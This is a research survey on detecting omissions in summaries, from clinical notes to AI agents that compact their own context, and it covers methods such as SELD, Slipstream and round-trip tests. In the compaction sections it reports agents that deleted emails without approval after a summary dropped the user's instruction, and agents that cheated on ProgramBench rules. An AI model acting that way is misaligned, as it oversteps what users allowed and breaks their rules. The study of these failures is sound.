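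On individual news summaries from SummEval, QuestEval's recall correlated more with experts' ratings of relevance (0.38) than with their ratings of consistency (0.31). Its precision correlated more with consistency (0.47) than with relevance (0.22). We would expect this if recall and precision detect different faults, although none of the correlations is strong.

### How much do models find?

Testing the source-first direction requires a record of what a shortened text has lost. Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) built one in *INFOLOSSQA* from 104 abstracts of medical trials that GPT-4 had rewritten for lay readers. For each abstract, two of three annotators with linguistics training independently compared the original with the simplified version, imagining a patient who could benefit from understanding the trial. They wrote 1,000 questions that can be answered from the original abstracts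 but only vaguely, or not at all, from the simplified versions.

About 26% of the questions concerned deletions, and the other 74% concerned oversimplification, where the information is still present but too vague. One trial found that electrical muscle stimulation during exercise improved the function of an artery in the arm. In the simplified version, this became an improvement in "arm function", which a patient could take to mean strength. The largest share of the questions, 42%, came from the abstracts' methods sections, and only 3.5% came from the conclusions. The simplified texts were nearly as long as the originals, averaging 271 tokens against 312, so deletions probably make up a larger share of the loss in real summaries.

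The researchers asked three language models to find the losses and write the questions themselves. They also built a pipeline that uses *entailment*, the relation between a text and a statement that follows from it. A language model splits the source into short single facts, and a classifier decides whether each one follows from the simplified text. Another prompt turns the facts that do not follow into questions. The first three columns below show how much of the annotators' list each method recovered. The last column shows how often the method's questions were false alarms, meaning that the simplified text already answered them.

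| Method | Fully recovered | Partly recovered | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15% | 4% | 81% | 37% |
| Llama2-70B | 16% | 4% | 80% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 29% | 4% | 67% | 9% |
| Entailment pipeline | 23% | 22% | 56% | 26% |

The pipeline found the most omissions, partly because it used 16.5 questions per document, compared with the annotators' 9.6. GPT-4 was far more precise but missed two thirds of the omissions on the list.

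These models date from 2023, but checking fact by fact still helped in 2026. Fox and colleagues removed known facts from notes of medical consultations and asked models to judge the notes against the transcripts. The best design that gave each note an overall score flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance. They then had a model list the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation, and check whether the note included each one. This caught 24.6% of the omissions, with false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt that gave the same instructions and let the model reason caught 36.9%, with false alarms on 6.2% of complete notes.

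A physician reviewed ten notes on which the fact-by-fact pipeline and the best overall judge disagreed, without knowing which method had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline every time. One of those notes omitted an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin. Ten cases is a small sample, and the physician was an author of the study. The pipeline still missed more than 60% of the omissions.

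### Looking for gaps between vectors

*Détection des omissions dans les résumés médicaux générés par les grands modèles* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) presents EmbedKDECheck, which uses a small separate model to check for omissions, rather than questions or a large language model. The small model combines FastText and Word2Vec, two older techniques that assign each word a vector based on the words that appear near it. The researchers tuned it on 32 million words of medical text from a partner hospital, which took about an hour and a half on a laptop processor.

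EmbedKDECheck cuts the source and summary into pieces and finds their vectors. It then uses *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bell-shaped bump on each summary vector and adds the bumps together:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − xᵢ)

Here the xᵢ are the n summary vectors and K is the bump. The density f is high near the summary's content and low elsewhere. Each piece of the source, X, then gets a score:

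score(X) = f(X) / (lowest f at any word of the summary)

A low score marks a piece of the source as an outlier, meaning it is more isolated than the most isolated word in the summary. Narrower bumps make the method more sensitive, so it picks up smaller omissions but also more noise.

Applied to the discharge note, the method could miss the omission of the penicillin allergy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lowest density at any summary word is 0.02. "Daughter" has no close neighbour in the summary, so its density might be 0.004 and its score 0.2, which suggests an omission. "Penicillin" is close to "doxycycline", because both are antibiotics and appear in similar sentences. Its density might be 0.03 and its score 1.5, which suggests that the summary covers it. This risk arises because vectors of this kind represent topics better than claims. The method might still flag "allergic",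 unless the summary wrongly said "no known allergies", which would give that word a close neighbour too.

French privacy law kept the researchers from testing on real records. They disguised 50 anonymised reports, had GPT-4 write variations, and ended up with 674 synthetic reports averaging 353 words. Two medical experts could barely tell the synthetic reports from real ones. When experts reviewed summaries of 90 reports without seeing the labels, they were 95% accurate at telling complete summaries from those with omissions.

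Among the baselines, SelfCheckGPT compares a summary with eight other summaries of the same report. ChainPoll and G-Eval prompt a language model directly about omissions. GPTScore, as the researchers implemented it, measures the similarity between a vector for the source and one for the summary. Compute is measured in trillions of operations.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | Estimated compute |
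|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmbedKDECheck | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| SelfCheckGPT with GPT-4 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 8,804 |
| ChainPoll with GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 4,404 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 2,936 |
| GPTScore | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 2.14 |

The two GPT-4 judges caught almost every omission, but about a third of their alarms were false. EmbedKDECheck best balanced catching omissions against raising false alarms, and it used roughly 80,000 times less compute than SelfCheckGPT. These are strong results for such a simple method, but I would not expect them to carry over unchanged to a real hospital chart, which may be repetitive and hundreds of sentences long. The scores show that the method flags the right summaries, but not that the passages it marks are the ones that matter.

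### Choosing between them

Oukelmoun and colleagues did not test a question-based score, so we can compare the two approaches only by their design and separate results. The vector approach is much faster. *MQAG* (2023), a multiple-choice relative of QAGS, takes about three seconds per question on an old graphics processor, so 100 questions would take about five minutes. Newer hardware shortens this, but one model must still write each question and another must answer it.

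Reporting an omission as a question and answer is much clearer than reporting a low density score. A clinician who reads "Which drug is he allergic to? Penicillin" knows exactly what to add to the summary, whereas the score only identifies a passage or topic.

Despite that clarity, question-based methods depend on their question generator and miss any omission that no question covers. QuestEval builds its questions around names and nouns, so it may not include one about whether a symptom was absent. MQAG's generator was trained on English exams from China, and its developers warn that its questions may take on that style. These methods also depend on the model that answers the questions. When Manakul and Gales gave a QAGS-style score an answering model that could read 4,096 tokens instead of 512, the score's agreement with human judges on long podcasts did not improve. They suspect this was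 because the model had been trained on short passages. EmbedKDECheck needs no questions, but it similarly depends on its word vectors and the width of its bumps.

### Which omissions matter?

The main objection to all these methods is that a summary is supposed to leave things out, so a detector that reports every missing fact will flag every good summary. Fox and colleagues found that a simple method had this problem. It checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that did not fully cover them, which included 98.7% of the complete notes.

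The source text also doesn't determine which facts belong in a summary. Scialom and colleagues note that the buyer and the seller in a contract may want different things from a summary of it. Even the InfoLossQA annotators, who imagined the same patient, agreed only moderately on which sentences had lost something important. The best reply to this objection is that the user or the task has to specify what is important, and the detector can then look for missing facts that meet that standard. Researchers have tried several ways to supply such a standard.

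QuestEval learns its weights from past summaries, treating a question as important if a human-written summary of the same article answers it. The share of important questions that a summary left unanswered had a correlation of −0.34 with its relevance rating, while answering unimportant questions had almost no correlation with the rating (−0.06). But a learned weight can hide an omission. In the discharge note, suppose the four answered questions have a weight of 0.8 each and the unanswered question about the visit has a weight of 0.1. If the unanswered question about the allergy has a weight of 0.9, recall is 0.76. If past summaries seldom mentioned allergies and its weight is only 0.1, recall rises to 0.94, and the summary looks nearly complete despite omitting the allergy.

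Lin and Welch apply the same idea to hospital records. Their model learned from 3,500 admissions which sentences doctors tend to include in the narrative part of a discharge summary. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences most likely to belong in that narrative, and a language model checks whether the summary covers them. In a review of 25 admissions, at least one of two clinicians confirmed 56% of the method's top ten candidates per summary as meaningful omissions, compared with 33% when a language model judged importance instead. Both clinicians confirmed 28% and 7%, respectively. The study did not measure how many omissions the method missed.

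Past summaries are an imperfect standard. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in each note. In the larger collection, missing facts made up 56% of discrepancies. A detector that learns from such notes may learn to treat omissions as normal and fail to report them.

Another option is to weight each fact by its effect on a decision. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simulated differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. The weights therefore depend on the task chosen. A penicillin allergy, for example, would get little weight in a diagnosis task because it hardly changes which disease a patient is likely to have, even though it can determine which treatment is safe.

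The most direct approach is to write down how to grade importance. When Fox and colleagues asked two leading models to grade the importance of the same details without guidance, the models agreed with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, two models reached 0.66, although they were a different pair grading different facts. A clinician outside the study then applied the rubric to 12 findings, matching the existing grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

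## Agents that summarise their own history

An AI agent that summarises its own history often has to continue from the summary alone, whereas a clinician who doubts a summary can usually reopen the chart. A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its *context window*. A long-running agent fills this window with tool outputs, failed attempts and reasoning. Compaction makes room by replacing most of that history with a shorter text. Zhang and colleagues trained SumOne for this task.

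The software that runs the agent counts the tokens and starts compaction when they reach a threshold. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold at 90–95% of the context window. Some developers compact much earlier, because models become less accurate as their context grows, even when it contains everything they need. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads.

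After compaction, the context normally contains the developer's standing instructions, the summary and often the last few steps word for word. Some designs also keep the user's original request. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) describes a design that never compresses it. In the set-up Salle and colleagues tested, the summary replaces the request along with everything else.

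### Summaries of summaries

A long task needs many compactions, and the model writes each new summary from the last one:

Sₜ = C(Sₜ₋₁, Hₜ)

Here C is the *compactor*, the model that writes the summary. Sₜ is the summary after compaction number t, Hₜ is the history since the previous compaction, and S₀ is empty. The third summary is therefore

S₃ = C(C(C(S₀, H₁), H₂), H₃)

The compactor read the first stretch of history, H₁, only once, and afterwards worked from its own summary of it. By the data-processing inequality, S₃ cannot contain more information about H₁ than S₁ did, unless the agent came across the same material again. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that existing research offers no formal guarantees about what compaction preserves.

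Small losses add up over many compactions. One model in Salle and colleagues' experiments averaged 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold. If each compaction had a 95% chance of keeping a particular fact, the fact would survive ten compactions 60% of the time and 28 compactions 24% of the time. False statements build up too, because once a summary presents a guess as a fact, the next compactor no longer has the history needed to detect the error.

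*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much recent events still influence an agent after one compaction. The researchers used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps to complete tasks. At each decision, they sampled the agent's next action 24 times under several versions of its context and compared these actions with its choices under the full history. On a scale where 0 means identical behaviour, the difference was 0.149 when the agent had the previous summary plus the uncompressed recent history. It rose to 0.233 when the compactor merged the recent history into the summary, and to 0.289 when the researchers left the recent history out. The updated summary therefore closed only about two fifths of the gap between having no recent history and having all of it.

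### Rules disappear before goals

Salle and colleagues compared five ways of compacting an agent's history. In the standard one, the agent wrote its own summary. The others also cleared old tool outputs, saved a full copy of the history to disk, removed the agent's reasoning first, or had a smaller model write the summary. They tested these on PaperBench (reproducing machine-learning research), ProgramBench (rebuilding a program without seeing its code) and PostTrainBench (training a small language model). The informative results come from three models, because a fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely compacted its history.

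Task scores often did not drop with more frequent compaction. Lowering the compaction threshold from 380,000 to 160,000 tokens caused many more compactions but made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, dropped from about 0.60 to 0.38 on PaperBench. None of the alternatives beat the standard method, and removing reasoning or using a smaller summariser lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points.

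The summaries preserved the rules much less well. ProgramBench's instructions forbid copying the original program or using the internet, and require an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these three rules, even though the summarising prompt asked for constraints that should persist. The table, by contrast, averages over all summaries in a run.

| Model | Rules dropped (of 3) | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
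|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

The average loss grew to 1.93 rules by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth. Some of this growth may reflect a changing mix of models, since Opus 4.6 dropped the fewest rules and also compacted less often than the GPT models. A language model counted the losses. One researcher checked 110 of the summaries without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreement was high (a kappa of 0.80 to 0.96, depending on the rule). In most disagreements, the model had wrongly counted a rule as kept, so the true losses are probably slightly higher.

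The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates more on what it needs to continue the task than on the rules it needs to continue correctly. This explanation fits data from 44 real coding sessions between users and agents, in which the next summary kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

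In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found far heavier losses. They inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into histories of about 100,000 tokens, and on average only 17% survived compaction. The two figures are hard to compare because Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models, and the inserted instructions often had little to do with the surrounding conversation. Retention was also higher in shorter histories, reaching about 90% on one dataset at 10,000 tokens. The most effective remedy was to have a separate model extract the user's constraints and append them to the compacted context, which raised retention above 90%.

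### Plans that turn into facts

Compaction also adds material. Of the 29 compaction prompts that Min and Chen collected from widely used agent systems, 21 call for decisions or next steps, some of which the compactor has to make up. In 667 summaries from AppWorld, 68% of the entries listing open tasks had no support in the environment's outputs or the previous summary, compared with 3% of the entries listing exact identifiers. These percentages are upper limits, because the model that checked the entries tended to reject some supported ones.

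Once such an entry is in the summary, the agent can't tell it from an established fact. In one task, a user asked the agent to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend had not asked for. Of 35 failed runs the researchers traced, 29 failed when the agent acted on a specific summary entry. Of those entries, 22 were not supported by any output, and three contradicted an output.

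Chen, Pan and colleagues, by contrast, attribute roughly 90% of compaction failures in their web-search and programming tasks to omissions. The tasks probably explain the difference. An AppWorld agent can recover from many omissions because it still has the original request and can query the apps again. But nothing prompts it to doubt a false instruction.

Min and Chen's remedy is a source check that needs no labels. After each compaction, software splits the summary into entries and retrieves related passages from the history. A judge model estimates the probability that each entry contains information from the environment or the previous summary, and the software deletes entries whose probability is too low. The judge had an AUROC of 0.905 against human labels. With the check, the share of tasks that agents solved in all three runs rose by between 2.1% and 8.9% across two benchmarks and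 two agent models.

The method only deletes entries, so it cannot repair an omission and could cause one. The check does not count the user's request as a source, so it may remove an entry that only restates a rule from that request. This is harmless when the request stays in the context, but in a set-up like Salle and colleagues', the deleted entry might be the last copy of the rule.

### Why task success is a poor detector

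The obvious label-free test is whether the agent still finishes its task. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through and had 12 models each compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from each summary, with as many actions as the original run had left. It finished 68.5% of tasks with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best model, and 56.7% on average. The strict limit on actions may explain some of the failures, since an agent with its full history can also need more actions on a second attempt.

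The effect of compaction depended heavily on where the agent's progress was stored. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. In the last two columns, the agent had neither its history nor a summary.

| Point of compaction | Web search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, existing files only | Coding, from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 | 35.5 |
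| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 | 15.6 |

A programming agent can reopen its files, and at the 25% point it did slightly better with the files alone than with the files and a summary. A search agent's findings exist mostly in its history, so later compaction could lose more of them. A high score on a coding benchmark can therefore mean that the summary was good or that the agent barely needed it.

Files don't usually contain the rules that a user gave in conversation. Dropping a rule may not lower the task score either, and could raise it if the rule forbade a shortcut. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but after compaction it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. Restating the instruction after compaction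 reduced this to 13.

Even watching for violations would have missed most of the loss. The instruction had disappeared from 75 of the 100 summaries, but only 28 of those sessions led to a deletion. In the other 47, the agent still behaved properly. These cases resemble silent evidence loss, in which the evidence for an answer disappears but the answer stays the same. The agent could still need the missing instruction in a later step.

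Rule loss does not explain every violation. In Salle and colleagues' ProgramBench runs, agents that cheated started doing so before the first compaction. The researchers suggest that violations could instead cause rule loss, since an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it when it summarises.

Task success is also known only at the end of a run, and that single result depends on every summary in the run. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) point out in *RECAP* that this makes task success a noisy training signal for any one summary. The agent may recover from a bad summary and succeed, or fail after a good one because of an unrelated mistake.

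### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

Slipstream, the system built by Chen, Pan and colleagues, tests each summary separately. Normally, an agent stops and waits for its summary. Everything it does afterwards depends on that summary, so its actions may look coherent even when something important is missing. In Slipstream, the agent carries on with its full history while the compactor writes the summary. It takes an average of 2.1 further steps in that time on web-search tasks and 3.7 on programming tasks. These steps show some of the information the agent needed.

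A judge model then compares the summary with the new steps. It gives one mark out of ten for whether the summary supports the same plan and another for whether it contains the facts the steps relied on. If the average is at least seven, the agent switches to the summary, with the new steps added at the end. Otherwise, the system repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis.

In one of the researchers' examples, a search agent had three candidate answers and had partly verified one of them, Tom, the correct answer. The summary listed only the other two, so an agent continuing from it would never return to Tom. An agent with the full history would continue verifying Tom next, and this difference reveals the omission.

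The researchers compared Slipstream with ordinary compaction using two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Seed-OSS-36B, at three thresholds each. Accuracy rose in every comparison, by 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points on programming and 1.3 to 4.6 on web search. Tasks also took 11% to 40% less time because the agent no longer had to wait for compaction to finish. In a further test on programming tasks, the agent again kept working during compaction, but every summary was accepted unchecked. Most of the time saving remained, but accuracy was close to that of ordinary compaction, so the gain in accuracy came from the check.

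Judging and repairing summaries took less than 1% of the running time. Running the compactor alongside the agent adds more overhead because it requires spare computing capacity. The judge can be a small model, since models with two or three billion parameters kept most of the benefit.

Slipstream can detect only losses that affect the next few steps. On programming tasks, 12% of compaction errors first showed up after more than three steps, too late for a typical check. If a summary omits a rule about deleting files, the check will probably miss the omission while the agent is only reading files. Slipstream also averages its two marks, so a summary with ten for its plan and four for its facts scores seven and passes, although the judge's instructions describe a four as missing key information that could cause confusion.

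### Replaying from the same state

Another approach is to save the environment at the moment of compaction and run the agent from that point several times, with and without the new summary. Min, Wu and colleagues did this in AppWorld. They let the agent take up to five actions each time and counted those that produced an error or repeated an earlier call. The harm from a summary is the difference between the two averages:

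ΔG = average G with the summary − average G without it

where G is the number of failed or repeated actions in one replay. The subtraction is needed because agents also make mistakes with their full history.

Across 590 compactions and 4,640 replays, the summary added an average of 0.108 failed actions at the first step, or about one for every nine compactions. Repeated calls increased mainly from the second step onward, which suggests that agents first made failed calls and then tried to recover the lost information.

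The comparison with a full history makes repeated work easier to interpret. *T1* (2026) describes the training of agents that work in a computer terminal. In one training run, a configuration error made 98.3% of full summaries fail, so the software kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated finished work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. But the higher turn count alone could equally have meant that the agents were doing more useful work.

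Running each task more than once can also reveal whether compaction makes an agent's results less consistent. Without compaction, the model MiniMax-M3 solved 94.0% of AppWorld's test tasks in at least one of two runs and 77.4% in both, so its results differed between runs on 16.6% of tasks. With a standard compaction prompt, it solved 83.3% in at least one run and 59.5% in both, and the share with differing results rose to 23.8%.

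Min and colleagues used the replay scores to find better and worse summaries of the same history, then had a model rewrite the compaction prompt to favour the better kind. This raised average accuracy from 71.4% to 77.1%, compared with 85.7% without compaction. The method suits testing and tuning more than live use, because it needs many extra runs and an environment that can return to an earlier state. Min and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss silent corruption. For example, an agent that deletes emails without permission gets no error message and doesn't repeat any actions.

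RECAP compares behaviour without replaying anything. The agent continues from its summary, and the same model then calculates how probable each token of the agent's actions would have been with the full history. A large difference between these probabilities and those calculated from the summary counts against the summary. This could flag the unauthorised deletions, since they should be improbable when the instruction is still in the context, but only if they occur before the next compaction, when the measurement stops. Jiang and colleagues used the signal to train a four-billion-parameter agent, which scored 4.6 points higher on a web-search benchmark and 4.3 points higher on a programming benchmark than one trained on task success alone. The training also adjusted the agent's actions directly, so better summaries may explain only part of the improvement.

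### Editing a document and undoing the edit

An agent's running summary is a document that a model keeps rewriting. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested how well models preserve documents through repeated rewriting in general. Their method, a *round trip*, needs no correct answers from people. A model makes a reversible edit to a document, and in a separate session it receives the edited version and instructions to undo the change. If s is the original and ŝ the result, the score is

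score = similarity(s, ŝ)

A perfect model would return the original content and score 100%. In one example of a round trip, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one in date order. Because each round trip should restore the original, the researchers could run ten in a row, or 20 edits, and track how errors accumulated.

The researchers built 310 test cases from real documents in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and recipes. The documents were mostly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but unnecessary material. For each field, they wrote a program that scores how well the content of two documents matches, so changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot. General-purpose similarity measures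 were poor substitutes. On the harder cases, even GPT-5.4's ratings had a correlation of only 0.47 with the specialised scores.

All 19 models lost content. After 20 edits, they had lost about 50% on average, and the best three had lost about 25%. The table gives selected scores.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
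| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

These models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, given how much GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-4o in 16 months, but the pattern of errors is still informative. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20, so results after a few edits were a poor guide to results after many. Models completed some round trips almost perfectly, then lost 10 points or more in a single one. These large losses accounted for at least 80% of the total damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly corrupted it, which is harder to notice because the document still looks complete.

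Performance varied widely by field. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved at least 98% of the content after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Tools for editing files and running code did not help the four models tested with them, and GPT-5.4's final score dropped from 71.5% without the tools to 68.3% with them.

A model can score 100% on a round trip by returning the document unchanged both times. To see how often models avoided the work, the researchers had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 edits. It judged that models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8% of the edits, but only part in 16.7%. A partial edit is easier to undo, so the scores may be somewhat too high. The scores also don't show whether an error happened during the edit or while undoing it.

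Summarising falls outside the test because it deletes content and so can't be reversed. The researchers made some other irreversible edits reversible by having the model keep a record, such as saving the original order of a document's sections in a separate file before rearranging them. Doing the same for a summary would mean saving all the deleted text, and the test would then measure whether the model could copy that text back. Round trips therefore measure how well a model preserves content it is supposed to keep, but not how well it chooses what to leave out, so a model with a perfect score could still drop the instruction about emails from its next summary.

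## Comparing a reader model's preferences before and after compression

A *reader model*, which uses a text to answer questions, can give the same answer even after compression removes the evidence for it. Lei and Liu call this *silent evidence loss*. In their example, a US travel guide contains the line "Drive on the right", and a user asks which side of the road cars drive on. Compression deletes the line, but the reader model still answers "the right" because that is its default guess. The system then passes the shortened guide to another reader model, which answered "the right" with the full guide but now gives its own default, "the left".

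The usual safeguard is *answer agreement*. The system asks the same question with the original and the compressed text, and accepts the compression if the answers match. It would have accepted the shortened guide, because the first model's answer stayed the same. SELD, the Silent Evidence Loss Detector that Lei and Liu published in November 2026, compares the model's preferences among all possible answers, including those it does not give. SELD needs no training, unlike the overflow detectors that researchers train on compressed vectors.

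### How often answers survive

In 63% to 78% of the matched pairs in Lei and Liu's development data, neither deleting a key sentence nor deleting an equally long harmless one changed the answer. They also used MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts. Each question has one context that is enough to answer it and another that officially is not. When a model answered correctly from the first context, it gave the same correct answer from the second about one time in five.

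Deleting key information can leave one model's answer unchanged (a silent loss) but still change another's. The researchers gave contexts with such deletions to a second model from a different family. In 6 of 10 model pairings, these deletions changed the second model's answer more often than matched harmless deletions did. But the second model's accuracy clearly fell in only one of the ten pairings, so there is still little evidence that silent losses do much harm downstream.

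Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, found that leading models of the time answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the context did not contain enough information. Often the model had learned the answer in training. Sometimes it guessed correctly, which is easy with yes/no questions, or combined partial evidence with what it had learned.

Lei and Liu examined 751 cases in which the model's answer stayed the same even though the deletion had removed the only mention of the answer or of a linking entity. With no text, the model answered correctly in only 87 of them. They conclude that remembered facts explain few of the surviving answers. However, this count leaves out cases in which the model's default answer was wrong.

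Some evidence loss shows up in a reader model's answers. In a pilot study in *KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026), accuracy was more than 80 percentage points lower with unfaithful compressed texts than with faithful ones. The benchmark itself checks the compressed text directly, by testing whether each fact needed to answer a question follows from it. The best of 17 compressors, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, kept every required fact in only 66.8% of cases, although the sources averaged 3,100 tokens. This test is more direct than comparing a reader's answers, but it needs a list of the required facts for every question, which a system in ordinary use does not have.

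### Calculating the score

SELD compares two complete sets of next-token probabilities, one from the original context O and one from the compressed context X:

1. Give the reader model the question and O, and record the log-probability of every vocabulary token at the first answer position.
2. Do the same with X.
3. Centre each list by subtracting its own average from every entry.
4. Calculate one minus the cosine of the angle between the two centred lists.

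In symbols,

SELD(X) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a is the centred list for O, b is the centred list for X, and ‖a‖ is the length of a as a vector. The score is 0 when the two lists have the same pattern and grows as the patterns diverge. It equals one minus the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens: "right", "left", "both" and "neither". With the original guide, the model's raw scores for them are (6, 3, 1, −2). With the compressed guide they are (6, 1, 3, −2), so "left" and "both" have changed places. Raw scores can stand in for log-probabilities here because the two differ only by a constant, which centring removes. Both lists average 2, so the centred versions are (4, 1, −1, −4) and (4, −1, 1, −4), and

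SELD = 1 − (16 − 1 − 1 + 16) / 34 = 1 − 30/34 ≈ 0.12

The answer is "right" with a probability of 94.6% in both cases, so neither comparing the answers nor comparing their probabilities detects any difference.

If compression had instead doubled all the original scores, to (12, 6, 2, −4), the probability of "right" would have risen to 99.7%. But the centred list, (8, 2, −2, −8), would still point in the same direction as before compression, so SELD would be 0. SELD is designed to be unaffected by a uniform change in confidence.

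*Jensen–Shannon divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, does not separate these cases well. It is 0.025 bits when the two tokens swap places and 0.021 bits when the scores double. Lei and Liu show why with a formula that uses *temperature*, a number T by which a model divides its raw scores before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. As T grows,

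8VT² · JS → (‖a‖ − ‖b‖)² + 2 ‖a‖ ‖b‖ · SELD

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and JS is the divergence at temperature T. The first term measures the change in confidence and the second measures the change in pattern. In the example, the swap gives 0 + 8 and the doubling gives 34 + 0, so at high temperatures the divergence treats the doubling as the larger change. At ordinary temperatures there is a further problem, because the divergence depends mostly on the few most probable tokens.

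### Why the deletions must be equally long

Removing any text can change a model's output, and removing more text usually changes it more. If the deletions of evidence in a test were longer than the harmless deletions, a detector that only counted missing words would appear to detect lost evidence.

Length can also affect a model directly. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models did worse as researchers padded the input with whitespace, which contains nothing to distract them. However, *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) shows that the effect depends on the padding. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, a small Qwen model scored 59.1% without padding. When the input was padded to 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5% with neutral text and 36.0% with whitespace. Because the effect varies with the type of padding, no simple formula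 can correct a detector's score for length, so it is safer to compare texts of equal length.

Research on hallucination detectors, which try to spot false answers, shows how misleading a test can be without this precaution. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple rules based on answer length could match or beat some of the more sophisticated detectors.

Jain and Vedam (2026) had already argued in *CUE-R* that final answers hide the effects of evidence. They removed one retrieved passage at a time and measured the change in the model's behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of the measure depends on which passages the model reports using, and the rest on whether the answer and the model's stated confidence change. Removing a passage produced an average change of about 0.6 with Qwen-3 8B on one dataset. But a model cannot report using a passage that is no longer there, so some of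 this change follows automatically from the deletion. It is hard to tell how much without an equally long harmless deletion for comparison.

Lei and Liu's benchmark, SEL-Pairs, matches each deleted supporting sentence with a sentence that can be deleted harmlessly and has exactly the same number of tokens under the reader model's tokenizer. A detector passes if it scores the loss of the supporting sentence higher, and a tie counts as half a pass, so a detector that only counts missing tokens gets 50%.

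The main test used 2,414 questions and four reader models, which gave 4,459 pairs. The researchers chose the main comparisons before running any model on them. To study silent loss, they selected the pairs in which neither deletion changed the answer. Answer agreement ties on all of these pairs, so it scores exactly 50%.

### Results with single sentences

The table shows how often each check gave the evidence deletion the higher score when the answers were unchanged.

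| Check | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| SELD | 82.7% |
| Relevance model, without the reader | 75.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 70.3% |
| Adapted LUMINA score | 66.7% |
| Drop in the answer's likelihood | 53.9% |
| Answer agreement | 50% by definition |

SELD beat Jensen–Shannon divergence by 7.4 to 15.4 percentage points across all four reader models. The drop in the original answer's likelihood was barely better than guessing.

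The relevance model is the hardest baseline to beat. It was trained to rank passages by their relevance to a query, and it saw only the question and the deleted sentence. It still beat Jensen–Shannon divergence, which means much of the task is recognising that the deleted sentence is related to the question. SELD beat the relevance model by 7.0 points on average, but by only 2.4 points with the smallest reader model, a difference that could be due to chance.

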